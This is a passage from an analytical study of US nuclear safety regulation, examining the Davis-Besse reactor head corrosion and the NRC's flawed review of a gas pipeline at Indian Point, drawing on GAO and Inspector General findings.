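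The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the whole policy. Its *Comments on the Proposed Guidelines for Including Industry Initiatives* called the policy "voluntary self-policing" that was unenforceable and shut the public out of decisions. It gave the example of steam generators, in which thousands of thin tubes separate radioactive water from the clean water that drives the turbine. In the early 1990s NRC staff drafted a rule and a generic letter on cracked and thinning tubes. According to Public Citizen, the agency gave in to industry pressure, issued neither, and relied on an NEI programme that licensees had promised in December 1997 to adopt. The programme was still not in place when a tube burst at Indian Point 2, near New York City, in February 2000. The example shows that a promise can take years to have any effect at a plant, though it doesn't prove that the abandoned rule would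 have prevented the burst.

The industry had nearly the opposite worry. NUBARG's *Comments on NRC's Proposed Guidelines for Including Industry Initiatives* (2000), written by lawyers for a group of utilities, warned that a voluntary programme could become an obligation without passing the backfit rule's cost and safety tests. The lawyers argued that the NRC should justify any new requirement it wanted. They also shared some of Public Citizen's concern, because they thought the draft guidelines would let the NRC shift its own responsibility for adequate protection to the industry, despite the NRC's assurances to the contrary.

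Krupa (2000), in *Request for Comments on Proposed Guidelines for Including Industry Initiatives*, wrote for Entergy, a large nuclear operator, that the existing informal arrangements worked and that the guidelines would only add bureaucracy. He saw no basis for enforcing an initiative that went beyond the regulations. He also objected to informal information gathering because a regulation already controlled how the NRC could demand information from licensees. According to a letter from the Combustion Engineering Owners Group, an association of utilities that supported NEI's comments, NEI wanted the NRC to drop the guidelines as unnecessary, make rules for adequate protection and for worthwhile safety improvements, and respect the backfit rule.

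The staff decided to withdraw the guidelines, and the commissioners allowed this on 2 August 2001. Vietti-Cook's one-sentence record of the decision gives no reason. The comments suggest one, since Public Citizen thought the guidelines legitimised a retreat from regulation, while the industry thought they were the start of more regulation. The initiatives could continue case by case, as the industry had asked, but without the common procedure for tracking and inspection that Travers had considered essential.

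### How a reactor head cracks and corrodes

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, which means that the water carrying heat away from the fuel, at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, is under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction, because boron absorbs neutrons. The reactor vessel's lid, called the head, is a dome of carbon steel more than 6 inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles, each about 4 inches wide, passed through the head, most of them for control rods.

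The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack when stressed in hot reactor water. Manufacturers welded each nozzle to the head only near the inner surface. Once a crack goes through the nozzle wall or the weld, water can enter the narrow gap between nozzle and head and rise to the outside. An axial crack, which runs along the nozzle, mostly causes a leak. A circumferential crack, which runs around it, is more dangerous because the pressure can eventually break off the nozzle and shoot it out of the head, letting cooling water pour out through the hole.

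Leaking water can also corrode the head itself. The scientists who advised the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, explained in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the boric acid in the water grows more concentrated as the water evaporates, and that a dry crust can hide a wet and highly corrosive layer underneath. Engineers had expected the water to flash into steam on the hot surface and leave dry boric acid crystals, which hardly corrode steel.

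Industry tests had measured corrosion of up to 4 inches a year under such conditions. Davis-Besse refuelled every two years, so at that rate a leak that began just after one refuelling could corrode through the head before the next. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated the leak beside the worst damage at only 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources, up to 1 gallon a minute, but none through the walls of the reactor's cooling system.

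### The agreement of 1993

In 1991 a nozzle leaked at Bugey 3, a French reactor. The NRC asked what this meant for American plants, and the owners' groups (associations of utilities with reactors from the same manufacturer) submitted safety assessments. The groups concluded that axial cracks mattered little and that circumferential cracks were improbable. They wrote that if boric acid corroded a reactor vessel head, workers would notice the deposits during routine inspections well before the damage became serious.

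The NRC agreed in November 1993. It reserved judgement on circumferential cracks and encouraged the industry to find better ways of detecting small leaks. The agency's own investigators later examined this decision in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002. They found that the conclusion rested on several assumptions that neither the NRC nor the industry had verified:

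- Routine inspections for boric acid would reveal most nozzle leaks.
- Owners of reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, as Davis-Besse was, would inspect their heads more closely and repair leaks from the flanges above them, so that old deposits didn't hide new ones.
- A plant could safely run from one refuelling to the next with a leak that nobody had found.

The last assumption was hard to reconcile with tests showing 4 inches of corrosion a year. Some people at the NRC knew of those results, but most of the staff who needed them did not. The agency also decided against requiring inspections that could find cracks before they leaked, because of the radiation workers would receive. The task force found no sign that the industry had given the NRC detailed estimates of those doses.

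French regulators saw the same cracks and were more cautious. They wanted to prevent any crack from going right through a nozzle while a reactor was running. They required plants to remove the insulation and look at the head at every refuelling, and to test the nozzles with electric currents that reveal cracks in the metal. The tests became so frequent once a crack appeared that French operators found it cheaper to replace the heads. France and Sweden also installed more sensitive leak detectors, which no American owner of a pressurised water reactor did. (The NRC told GAO that such detectors could miss leaks as small as those from cracked nozzles. An NRC technical report of 1994 had described one that could detect 0.001 gallons a minute.)

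In 1996 NEI told the NRC that a leak would take more than six years to reduce a head's safety margins, and that nozzle cracking was therefore mainly an economic matter. The NRC disagreed that it was mainly economic, and in 1997 sent owners a generic letter asking how they planned to manage the cracking. The owners' groups answered on behalf of their members, and in 1998 NEI combined the answers into a single inspection programme. Plants would continue the visual inspections that the rules already required. NEI highly recommended voluntary electrical testing for the plants most likely to have cracks. The NRC accepted the programme. In November 1999 it closed the matter for Davis-Besse with a letter based on a standard form, without inspecting what the plant had done.

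### The ranking model

NEI's programme depended on knowing which plants' nozzles would crack first. The industry's model ranked plants by how likely their nozzles were to crack, and by 2001 the ranking was based on how long each reactor had run and how hot its head was. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the model predicted that Arkansas Nuclear One's first unit would not have cracked nozzles until more than 15 effective full-power years (the equivalent of 15 years' running at full output) after January 1997. A cracked nozzle was found there in February 2001, about four years after that date.

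French regulators had already decided that such models could not give credible predictions, partly because nobody could measure the stresses that machining and straightening left in a nozzle, and because identical samples of Alloy 600 cracked after very different times. Some NRC staff treated the model as a useful predictive tool, while others wanted to abandon it.

In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large circumferential nozzle cracks of a kind the industry had called improbable. Engineers then re-ranked every US pressurised water reactor by how many more years it would have to operate to reach the condition of Oconee's third unit. Plants within 5 years counted as highly susceptible, and Davis-Besse was correctly among them. But a plant ranked 14.3 years away also had three cracked nozzles. Such a ranking can help a regulator decide which plants to inspect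 first, and is much less useful for deciding how long a plant can go without inspection.

Duke Energy, Oconee's owner, had found the cracks there because it had cleaned the reactor head at the previous refuelling. The new deposits that revealed them measured less than a cubic inch at each nozzle and would have been easy to miss on a dirty head.

### The deadline and the extension

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of highly susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The owners of all but two plants planned to meet the date. The owner of D.C. Cook 2 proposed mid-January, and the NRC agreed because that reactor had recently been shut down for about a month. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling, due to begin on 31 March 2002.

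NRC staff had good reason to expect cracks. All six other reactors of the same make had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. A leak would have violated the plant's licence, which allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground. It could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and looking, which GAO called a Catch-22.

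The NRC staff instead drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used the five safety principles by which the NRC judges changes to a licence. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the principles, and they later doubted that it met even that one. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

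FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", since 7 degrees over seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The staff did consider the operator important, but they learned afterwards that FirstEnergy had planned to give the operator other duties as well.

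### The risk estimate

NRC staff also calculated the risk of waiting. They estimated that a nozzle at Davis-Besse would break off and cause a serious loss of cooling water about once in 50 years, a figure based partly on information from FirstEnergy. For the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, they used the company's own estimate of about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

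0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year,

or about once in 18,500 years. The NRC put the added risk over the seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000. (Simply taking seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure gives a slightly higher risk, about 1 in 140,000.)

These risks were high by the NRC's own standards. The cracked nozzles roughly doubled the plant's estimated risk of core damage. The NRC would not normally approve a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to that risk, and the cracked nozzles added more than five times that. Under its guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits, the NRC would normally accept an added risk of at most 1 in 2 million, a tenth of its estimate for the seven weeks. NRC officials told GAO that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed that they had used the figure of 1 in 200,000, although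 it appears in the assessment that the NRC sent FirstEnergy a year later.

More seriously, the staff calculated the chance of a nozzle breaking off but left out corrosion of the head. They believed, as the NRC had in 1993, that leaking water would dry out harmlessly or that someone would notice the deposits in time. They also did not analyse the uncertainty in their estimate, which GAO's scientific advisers thought was so large that the estimate was of doubtful value.

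How much the estimate mattered is unclear. Some officials told GAO that they had relied on it. One had ignored it but still favoured the extension, and another wanted a shutdown in December because he did not trust the data. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision.

### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002, and inspectors found cracks through three nozzles. In early March, nozzle 3 tipped over as workers withdrew the machine they had been using to repair it, although more than 6 inches of solid steel should have held the nozzle upright. The crew cleared about 900 pounds of deposits from the head and found a cavity beside the nozzle.

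The cavity in the reactor vessel head was about 5 inches long and up to 4 to 5 inches wide. It went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel to the stainless steel lining, which was about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the fuel would probably have melted if the emergency systems had then failed. In May 2004 the NRC estimated, with many caveats, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the lining gave way. On that estimate, the seven-week extension used up between about a tenth and a little under half of the time left at the end of December 2001. Repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

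### What the owner reported and what the NRC knew

FirstEnergy did not give the NRC complete and accurate information, as the agency's regulations require. Its work orders and later reports indicated that workers had cleaned the head during the refuelling of 2000, but the workers had left much of the acid in place, especially near the centre, where the cavity was. In autumn 2001 the company described its past inspections to the NRC to support its case for waiting. The task force examined the records of those inspections and interpreted them differently. Videotapes showed that from 1996 onwards deposits had kept anyone from inspecting the nozzles properly. For more than ten years FirstEnergy had also put off, mainly because of cost, a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect.

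NRC staff questioned FirstEnergy about the past inspections but did not look at the underlying records. The NRC task force thought that if the staff had done so, they might have realised in autumn 2001 that Davis-Besse was running with leaking nozzles.

The NRC's own inspectors had seen many of the warning signs of the previous three years, so misleading reports do not explain why the agency missed their significance. Leakage from the cooling system rose in 1998, and after a repair in 1999 it remained at least twice its earlier level. Boric acid settled on the coolers that regulate the air around the reactor, and workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, which failed hundreds of times. The monitors were part of the leak-detection system, and the clogging was probably a sign of a leak. NRC inspectors noted it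 in 1999 and called it a "distraction to plant personnel". That November, at FirstEnergy's request, the agency relaxed the plant's leak-detection requirements so that a clogged monitor would be less likely to force a shutdown.

A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling he had shown one of the NRC's resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor head. The inspector did not remember the photographs but did not dispute the account, and he told GAO that he would not have thought them important at the time. In 1991 the NRC had written a procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes. It never used the procedure at Davis-Besse, and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors rarely used it anywhere.

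The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so Davis-Besse got less attention. An agency that inspects licensees less closely because they have good reputations will have difficulty finding out when those reputations are wrong.

### The investigations and the NRC's reply

The task force, made up of NRC staff, concluded that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the NRC, FirstEnergy and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, and the NRC for failing to put together what it knew about the plant. It made 51 recommendations, including that the NRC check whether licensees had done what they promised in reply to important bulletins and generic letters, and that it write guidance on when to accept an owners' group's solution to a problem.

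The NRC rejected two of the 51 recommendations because it thought existing procedures covered them. One concerned how economic considerations affect decisions on inspecting and repairing nozzles. The other concerned how the NRC reviews industry technical reports that raise general safety issues but have not been formally submitted to it. By March 2004 the agency had carried out 21 recommendations, and a staff shortage had delayed some of the rest.

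The task force did not examine the decision to let the plant run until February, because the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, was already doing so. In December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support or refute its position. If the Inspector General was right, this was at least a mild form of capture by interest. One decision can't show that an agency repeatedly favours an industry, so the evidence falls short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss require. However, the missing records were the NRC's own fault. In a second report, in October 2003, the Inspector General blamed poor communication. Senior managers in the region were largely unaware of repeated reports of leaking acid at the plant.

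GAO, the only one of the three investigators outside the NRC, did not necessarily question the decision to allow the extension, given what the NRC knew at the time. But it concluded that the decision-making process lacked credibility, because the NRC had used guidance meant for another purpose, applied it loosely and relied on a faulty risk estimate. GAO also found that the NRC should have identified the corrosion earlier.

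The NRC agreed with many of these findings but thought the report unbalanced. It said GAO had not acknowledged that the agency must rely heavily on licensees for complete and accurate information. GAO answered that the NRC had chosen to assume FirstEnergy's information was complete and accurate, and could have asked for more. GAO's argument is stronger, because the NRC had specific reasons for doubt and was deciding whether to issue a shutdown order, even though no regulator can check everything a licensee writes.

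The NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations. It said it already had enough guidance on shutdowns. It also declined to assess licensees' safety culture, the priority that managers and staff give to safety, because such judgements were subjective and came too close to managing the plants. It later reversed part of this position. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a 2008 NRC brochure, the agency had by then changed its inspections and assessments so that they could better detect a weak safety culture. It had also ordered owners of susceptible plants to look for cracks before they leaked, set up a central group to study operating experience, and begun auditing every three years how licensees keep a sample of their commitments.

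### How far the policy contributed

The proposed guidelines cannot have caused the damage, because the NRC never adopted them. The mistaken judgement of 1993 came before Travers's paper. The boric acid programme that failed at Davis-Besse began with an NRC generic letter in 1988, so it was not a voluntary industry initiative. The NRC's failure to inspect the programme would have been just as harmful if a regulation had required the plant to have one.

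The NRC's reliance on voluntary industry programmes played a part in the damage at Davis-Besse, mainly from 1997 to 2001. In that period the NRC accepted NEI's inspection programme instead of requiring its own, and let each owner decide whether to run the tests that could have found cracks before they leaked. FirstEnergy did not plan any detailed inspection of the nozzles until 2002. The task force thought FirstEnergy could have found the leaks as early as 1996. If the NRC had required the tests that French regulators did, FirstEnergy would very probably have found the cracks before the cavity was so deep.

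Travers's exclusion of adequate protection would not have helped, because it applied only to problems that the NRC already regarded as threats to adequate protection. The agency had decided, largely on the basis of the industry's own analysis, that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern. That analysis led the NRC to treat the cracking as suitable for a voluntary programme, and it also gave the agency little reason to check whether the programme was working.

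## Safety evaluations by plant owners: the Indian Point gas pipeline

At Davis-Besse the NRC accepted the owner's account of its inspections without looking at the records. For most changes to a plant, the NRC gives the owner an even larger role. Owners replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new controls too often for the NRC to review every change beforehand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner decides whether a change needs the NRC's approval. If the owner decides it doesn't, the owner can make the change but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary later. NRC inspectors read a sample of these evaluations.

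In 2014 the sample included the owner's safety evaluation for Indian Point, a plant on the Hudson River 24 miles north of New York City, where a gas company wanted to lay a large pipeline across the site. The NRC did its own calculation and agreed with the owner that the pipeline was acceptable. In February 2020, *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines*, a report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, described serious flaws in the NRC's calculation.

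### The eight tests

The rule applies to changes in the plant or its procedures as the final safety analysis report describes them, and to tests and experiments that the report does not describe. A change to the technical specifications always needs a licence amendment, and therefore the NRC's approval. Any other change needs one only if it would do at least one of eight things:

1. Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent.
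2. Make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely.
3. Increase the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally.
4. Increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally.
5. Create the possibility of an accident of a different type.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel.
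8. Depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

In practice, owners decide what "minimal" and "different" mean by following NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in Regulatory Guide 1.187 in November 2000. Under this guidance, engineers first screen out changes that cannot harm any function described in the safety report, then apply the eight tests to the rest.

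NEI set numerical limits for some of the tests. An increase in dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within the value in the NRC's Standard Review Plan. If an accident would give a dose of 5 rem and the limit is 25 rem, the owner could accept an increase of up to 2 rem without asking the NRC, provided that the Standard Review Plan allowed 7 rem for that accident.

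The NRC staff later decided that owners could misread NEI's guidance on two of the tests, and clarified it in the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59 'Changes, Tests, and Experiments'* (2019). One was the eighth test, under which an owner may alter part of the method in its safety report if the results are conservative or essentially the same. The owner may also switch to another method that the NRC has approved for the intended use. NEI had merged these two options, so an owner could have defended an altered method by comparing its results with those of another method the NRC had once accepted.

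The second clarification concerned accidents of a different type. NEI had written that an accident did not count as different if it was "bounded" by accidents in the safety report, meaning that their effects were at least as bad. This makes sense for a small pipe that might break beside a large one, because the two breaks are related. But an owner could have used it to dismiss a wholly new kind of accident because some unrelated accident in the report was worse, so the staff told owners not to read it that way.

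The staff had noticed the first problem while reviewing what happened at San Onofre, a California plant whose owner had used the rule when it replaced the steam generators. Tubes in the new generators wore so quickly that one leaked in January 2012, and the plant never restarted. Owners had been using the endorsed text for more than 18 years when the staff published the clarifications.

### Digital controls

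The tests are hardest to apply to software. If several backup channels run the same program, one programming error can disable them all at once, and engineers have no good way to estimate how often that will happen. NEI wrote a separate document on digital upgrades, NEI 01-01, which the NRC endorsed in 2002. Owners used it to justify installing digital equipment without prior approval.

NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in the resulting evaluations, both in the engineering work and in the reasons owners gave for not needing an amendment. The NRC staff therefore drafted *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance* (2018), which explained how to write a "qualitative assessment", an argument, made without a calculated failure rate, that a digital system is unlikely to fail. The staff kept the endorsement of NEI 01-01 in force. They published a first draft of the clarification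 in July 2017 and rewrote it substantially after hearing from the industry and the public. They allowed 15 days for comments on the new version because they wanted to clear up misunderstandings quickly.

In November 2018 NEI also submitted Appendix D to NEI 96-07, on applying the eight tests to digital changes. The NRC endorsed the appendix in 2020, with qualifications. By then the staff could draw on years of owners' evaluations, which they had lacked in 2002. An agency can learn from how its endorsed guidance is used only if its inspectors read the evaluations licensees write under it.

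### The pipeline and Entergy's evaluation

Two gas pipelines, 26 and 30 inches in diameter, had crossed the Indian Point site since before its two working reactors began operating. In February 2014 Algonquin Gas Transmission asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, for permission to build a 42-inch line that would run at higher pressure. The new line would pass farther from the plant's safety-related equipment than the old ones did, but closer to eight items in a broader class, equipment "important to safety", which includes the tower for weather instruments.

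Entergy, the plant's owner, had not proposed the pipeline but had to evaluate it under 10 CFR 50.59 because it changed the external hazards described in the plant's safety report. Entergy hired consultants, who calculated the effects of fire, explosion and flying debris and estimated how often the pipe would fail. They assumed that valves three miles apart would close within three minutes of a rupture. They also counted extra protection on the stretch near the plant as reducing the risk, including thicker steel, deeper burial and concrete mats over the pipe.

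Two items, the weather tower and a building that stored old steam generators, failed the consultants' criteria. Entergy said it could get weather data another way and that damage to the building would not cause radiation doses above the NRC's limits. In August 2014 Entergy concluded that the pipeline would not significantly reduce the margin of safety and it did not need the NRC's prior approval.

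FERC had to decide whether to approve the pipeline but had little nuclear expertise. The NRC declined to become a formal partner in FERC's environmental review but agreed to supply information. FERC engineers later told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that FERC's commissioners had relied heavily on the NRC's judgement of whether the plant could shut down safely after a pipeline accident. The NRC's inspection of a single evaluation by the plant's owner became the federal government's main check on whether the pipeline endangered the reactors.

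### The NRC's calculation

An inspector from the NRC's regional office examined the site in September 2014, and a physical scientist at headquarters made a confirmatory analysis. For explosions he used Regulatory Guide 1.91. An analyst who follows this guide converts the escaping gas into an equivalent weight of TNT and then calculates how far away the blast pressure falls to 1 pound per square inch (psi), which the NRC treats as safe for the plant. The scientist's equations were

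W = M × H × Y / 4,500 and d = 45 × w^(1/3).

M is the mass of gas in kilograms, H is the heat from burning a kilogram of it (50,030 kilojoules) and Y is the share of that energy that goes into the blast. W is the equivalent mass of TNT in kilograms, w is the same quantity in pounds, and d is the safe distance in feet. Because of the cube root, doubling the mass of gas increases the safe distance by only 26 per cent.

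In the NRC's *Safety Review and Confirmatory Analysis*, dated 16 October 2014, the scientist concluded that a blast would not reach 1 psi at any safety-related equipment inside the plant's outer security fence. He accepted that it could damage equipment outside the fence, but wrote that the plant's safety report already covered worse damage from earthquakes and storms. He also estimated how often such an explosion would happen. He started from 0.0005 pipeline accidents per mile a year, over three miles, and assumed that 1 per cent would be complete breaks and that the gas would ignite in 5 per cent of those. This gives

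0.0005 × 3 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00000075 a year,

or about once in 1.3 million years. The regional office condensed his six pages to four and used them in an inspection report of 7 November, which agreed with Entergy that the pipeline needed no NRC approval. FERC approved the pipeline in March 2015.

The Inspector General's investigators obtained the scientist's working papers. For the point where the buried pipeline came closest to the plant, he had made four calculations:

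| Calculation | Gas release rate | Credit for extra protection | Safe distance met inside the fence? | Safe distance met outside the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum | None | No | No |
| 2 | Maximum | 65 per cent | No | No |
| 3 | Average | None | Yes | No |
| 4 | Average | 65 per cent | Yes | Yes |

He stopped when everything passed, and his report did not describe the four calculations or explain the credit. When the investigators asked for the basis of the 65 per cent, he said, "That is my call. That is my assumption." His branch chief at the time thought he appeared to have worked backwards from the result he wanted.

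The scientist argued that soil and concrete would slow the escaping gas, but he had no data on how much. A senior manager also objected that the protective features make a rupture less likely and were never intended to weaken a blast. FERC's approval, meanwhile, stated that the NRC had given no credit for these features.

The investigators found several other faults:

- Most of the scientist's report concerned a place where early plans had brought the pipeline above ground. The finished 42-inch pipeline stays underground throughout the site. Entergy submitted a revised evaluation in April 2015, but the NRC did not redo its own.
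- The plant's safety report did not contain the comparison with earthquakes and storms that the scientist had cited for equipment outside the fence.
- The November inspection report stated that the NRC had assessed flying debris, which it had not.
- The scientist, like Entergy's consultants, used ALOHA, a computer program that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) created for emergency crews at chemical spills. NOAA officials said it was unsuitable for gas at this pressure and could not model a buried pipe or a break that leaks from both ends.
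- The figure of 4,500 in the first equation came from a draft of Regulatory Guide 1.91. The final version, which the NRC had approved more than a year earlier, uses 4,420.

These faults differ greatly in importance. The wrong figure in the equation shortened the safe distance by only about 0.6 per cent. NOAA estimated that ALOHA's difficulty with high-pressure gas left out about 9 per cent of the flammable vapour, which shortened the distance by about 3 per cent. The credit for extra protection shortened it by about 30 per cent, if the credit meant counting only 35 per cent of the gas. The senior manager was not troubled by the above-ground location, because he thought an explosion there would reach farther than one underground.

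### Three minutes or six

A member of the public had challenged Entergy's evaluation in October 2014, before the NRC published its inspection report, by petitioning the agency to take enforcement action. He later argued that the pipeline's operators, in Houston, could not recognise a rupture and close the valves within three minutes. A pipeline safety specialist who appeared with him before the NRC's petition board in January 2015 explained that pressure in a long pipeline falls slowly, so operators might need 20 minutes to see that something was wrong.

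The NRC never confirmed the three-minute figure. When the investigators asked Enbridge, Algonquin's parent company, it estimated that its operators would need at least six minutes after detecting a leak. Enbridge also said that the operators would close valves about 14 miles apart, not three miles.

The petition board tried to find out whether the closing time mattered. It asked the scientist to assume that gas escaped for an hour, reasoning that if the plant was safe after an hour's release, it would also be safe after a three-minute one. He reported that the results hardly changed, and the NRC told the petitioner that the closing time was therefore unimportant. But the scientist had used one minute's worth of gas in both calculations. He told the investigators that he considered this more realistic because methane is lighter than air and disperses quickly. He also said that he had described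 his work accurately to the board, though his branch chief thought he had used the whole hour's gas.

The petitioner had made a questionable calculation of his own. He multiplied the amount of gas by 20 to scale it from three minutes to an hour, which extended the safe distance from 1,100 feet to about 3,000. The NRC replied that an hour's gas would not all remain over the site to explode. This is a good objection to the petitioner's figure, but the one-minute calculation still does not test a 60-minute release.

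The NRC also told the petitioner that a qualified engineer had reviewed the scientist's work. The engineer told the investigators that he had recommended someone better qualified. He spent about eight hours on the task, nearly all of it on Entergy's evaluation. To check the scientist's work, he downloaded ALOHA, entered the scientist's assumptions and got similar results. The NRC rejected the petition in September 2015, and the pipeline went into use in January 2017.

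### The independent review

After the Inspector General's report, the NRC's chairman ordered a new review. David Skeen, an NRC manager, led a team that had taken no part in the earlier work. According to an NRC press release (2020), the team included an expert from the federal pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), and drew on gas and fire specialists at Sandia National Laboratories. A mechanical engineer from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the team's work.

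The team reported in April, and Margaret Doane, the NRC's executive director, passed its conclusions to the commissioners. Doane (2020) explained in *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines* that the team found both Entergy and the NRC had used optimistic assumptions. The team also made its own evaluation and concluded that the reactors would remain safe if the pipeline ruptured. The pipeline was modern and subject to strict inspection, so a rupture was unlikely. If one happened, the equipment needed to shut down the reactors would still work, and the concrete structures around the spent fuel would withstand the heat and pressure.

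The argument from distance is stronger than the one the NRC used in 2014 because it does not depend on how long it takes to close a valve, the most disputed assumption in the earlier work. Federal pipeline rules define a potential impact radius, in feet, as 0.69 times the pipe's diameter in inches times the square root of its pressure in psi. For a 42-inch pipe at 850 psi, the radius is about 845 feet. Doane (2020) wrote to New York's Public Service Commission in May that all safety-related equipment was more than twice the radius away from the new pipeline. In recent accidents, damage had extended only to about 1.1 times the radius.

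The team reached its reassuring answer despite using a higher rupture rate than the scientist's 2014 figures imply. From PHMSA's accident data, it estimated about one rupture every 50,000 years per mile of pipe, compared with one every 200,000 years from the scientist's figures. The team also took no credit in its risk assessment for several features of the new pipeline that might make a rupture less likely.

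In *Public Release of Entergy's Revised Algonquin Pipeline Analysis*, Peter Harckham (2020), the state senator for the area, quoted Sandia's finding that six to seven minutes after a rupture, flammable gas could be near the security fence or starting to cross it. If it ignited, the blast would probably exceed 1 psi at the fence. By then, Enbridge estimated that diagnosing a rupture and closing a valve would take about eight minutes. Harckham accused the NRC of ignoring Sandia's finding and asked it to publish the revised analysis that Entergy was due to complete by 30 June.

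Sandia's result is a good reason to doubt the NRC's earlier assurance that closing times did not matter, but it does not contradict the team's conclusion about the reactors. A blast that exceeds the 1 psi limit at the fence could still leave the reactors able to shut down safely. The limit is cautious, and Entergy considered that structures it had evaluated for tornadoes could withstand 3 psi.

Doane accepted all of the team's recommendations. In *Tasking in Response to the Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines* (Doane, 2020), she told Skeen to have the staff ask Entergy to revisit its assumptions. She also gave the agency a year to improve its peer reviews, its handling of petitions and its work with other agencies.

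Doane declined a request from the Public Service Commission for a full study of all the pipelines at the site. The older 30-inch line was in one respect a more obvious concern, because some safety-related equipment stood much closer to it. In 2015 Entergy assumed that a rupture there could disable the emergency diesel generators, but found that the plant had other power sources outside the danger area. An NRC inspector then walked the route, examined the exposed equipment and checked that operators had procedures for restoring power. Doane thought a new study was unlikely to change the conclusion, and the risk was about to fall because the reactors were closing. Unit 2 shut permanently on 30 April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later.

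At the request of members of Congress, PHMSA commissioned another review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. PHMSA's *Transmittal of Oak Ridge National Lab Report* (2022) gives the laboratory's conclusion that a gas release from any of the three pipelines was unlikely to damage the structure of safety-related buildings or make the spent-fuel casks leak. The laboratory reached the same conclusion for the two older pipelines rupturing together.

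The NRC's 2014 conclusion that the reactors were safe was therefore probably right, although its calculation did little to support it. That conclusion does not settle whether Entergy needed approval. A plant can remain safe after a change that increases its risk more than minimally, and 10 CFR 50.59 is meant to let the NRC examine such a change before it happens.

### What makes a check independent

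A confirmatory analysis can be independent in its data, its model and the people who do it. In 2014 the NRC used someone other than Entergy's consultants, but he relied on the same three-minute assumption and computer program. Agreement between two calculations that share an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is correct. The engineer who repeated the scientist's work could have caught a typing error, but had no way to discover that the valves would take twice as long to close than assumed, which the investigators learned by asking the company that operated the valves.

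The 2020 review did better on all three counts, because PHMSA supplied accident data, Sandia modelled the gas, and the team had no earlier conclusion of its own to defend. Even so, the team relied on Enbridge for details of the pipeline, and the NRC had chosen the team to review the NRC's own work. The Oak Ridge study was more independent of the NRC, which did not commission it and commented only on the facts in a draft.

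The NRC has better tools for analyzing reactor accidents than it used for the Indian Point pipeline. Its TRACE code calculates how water and steam move through a reactor in accidents such as a pipe break. MELCOR, which Sandia develops for the NRC, simulates the melting of the fuel and the release of radioactive material. The agency also has its own probabilistic risk assessments of US plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. Analysts can check a licensee's estimate against these separately built models, though much of the plant data still comes from the licensee.

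The national laboratories employ specialists whom the NRC could not easily keep on its own staff, but they are not always separate from the work under review. Idaho National Laboratory, for instance, also contributed to the industry project behind NEI 18-04. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provides another group of experts, who mostly question others' analyses and seldom run their own.

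The NRC had specialists who could have checked the Indian Point calculation, but no procedure that would have brought them in earlier. The Inspector General's office identified two experts in gas plumes at another of the agency's regional offices, and a senior manager said in 2020 that he was inclined to have them redo the calculation. NRC managers confirmed that the agency had no formal process for peer review of this kind of work. The agency had also told the petitioner that the NRC's confirmatory calculations did not need the formal quality checks that licensees must apply to their own safety calculations.

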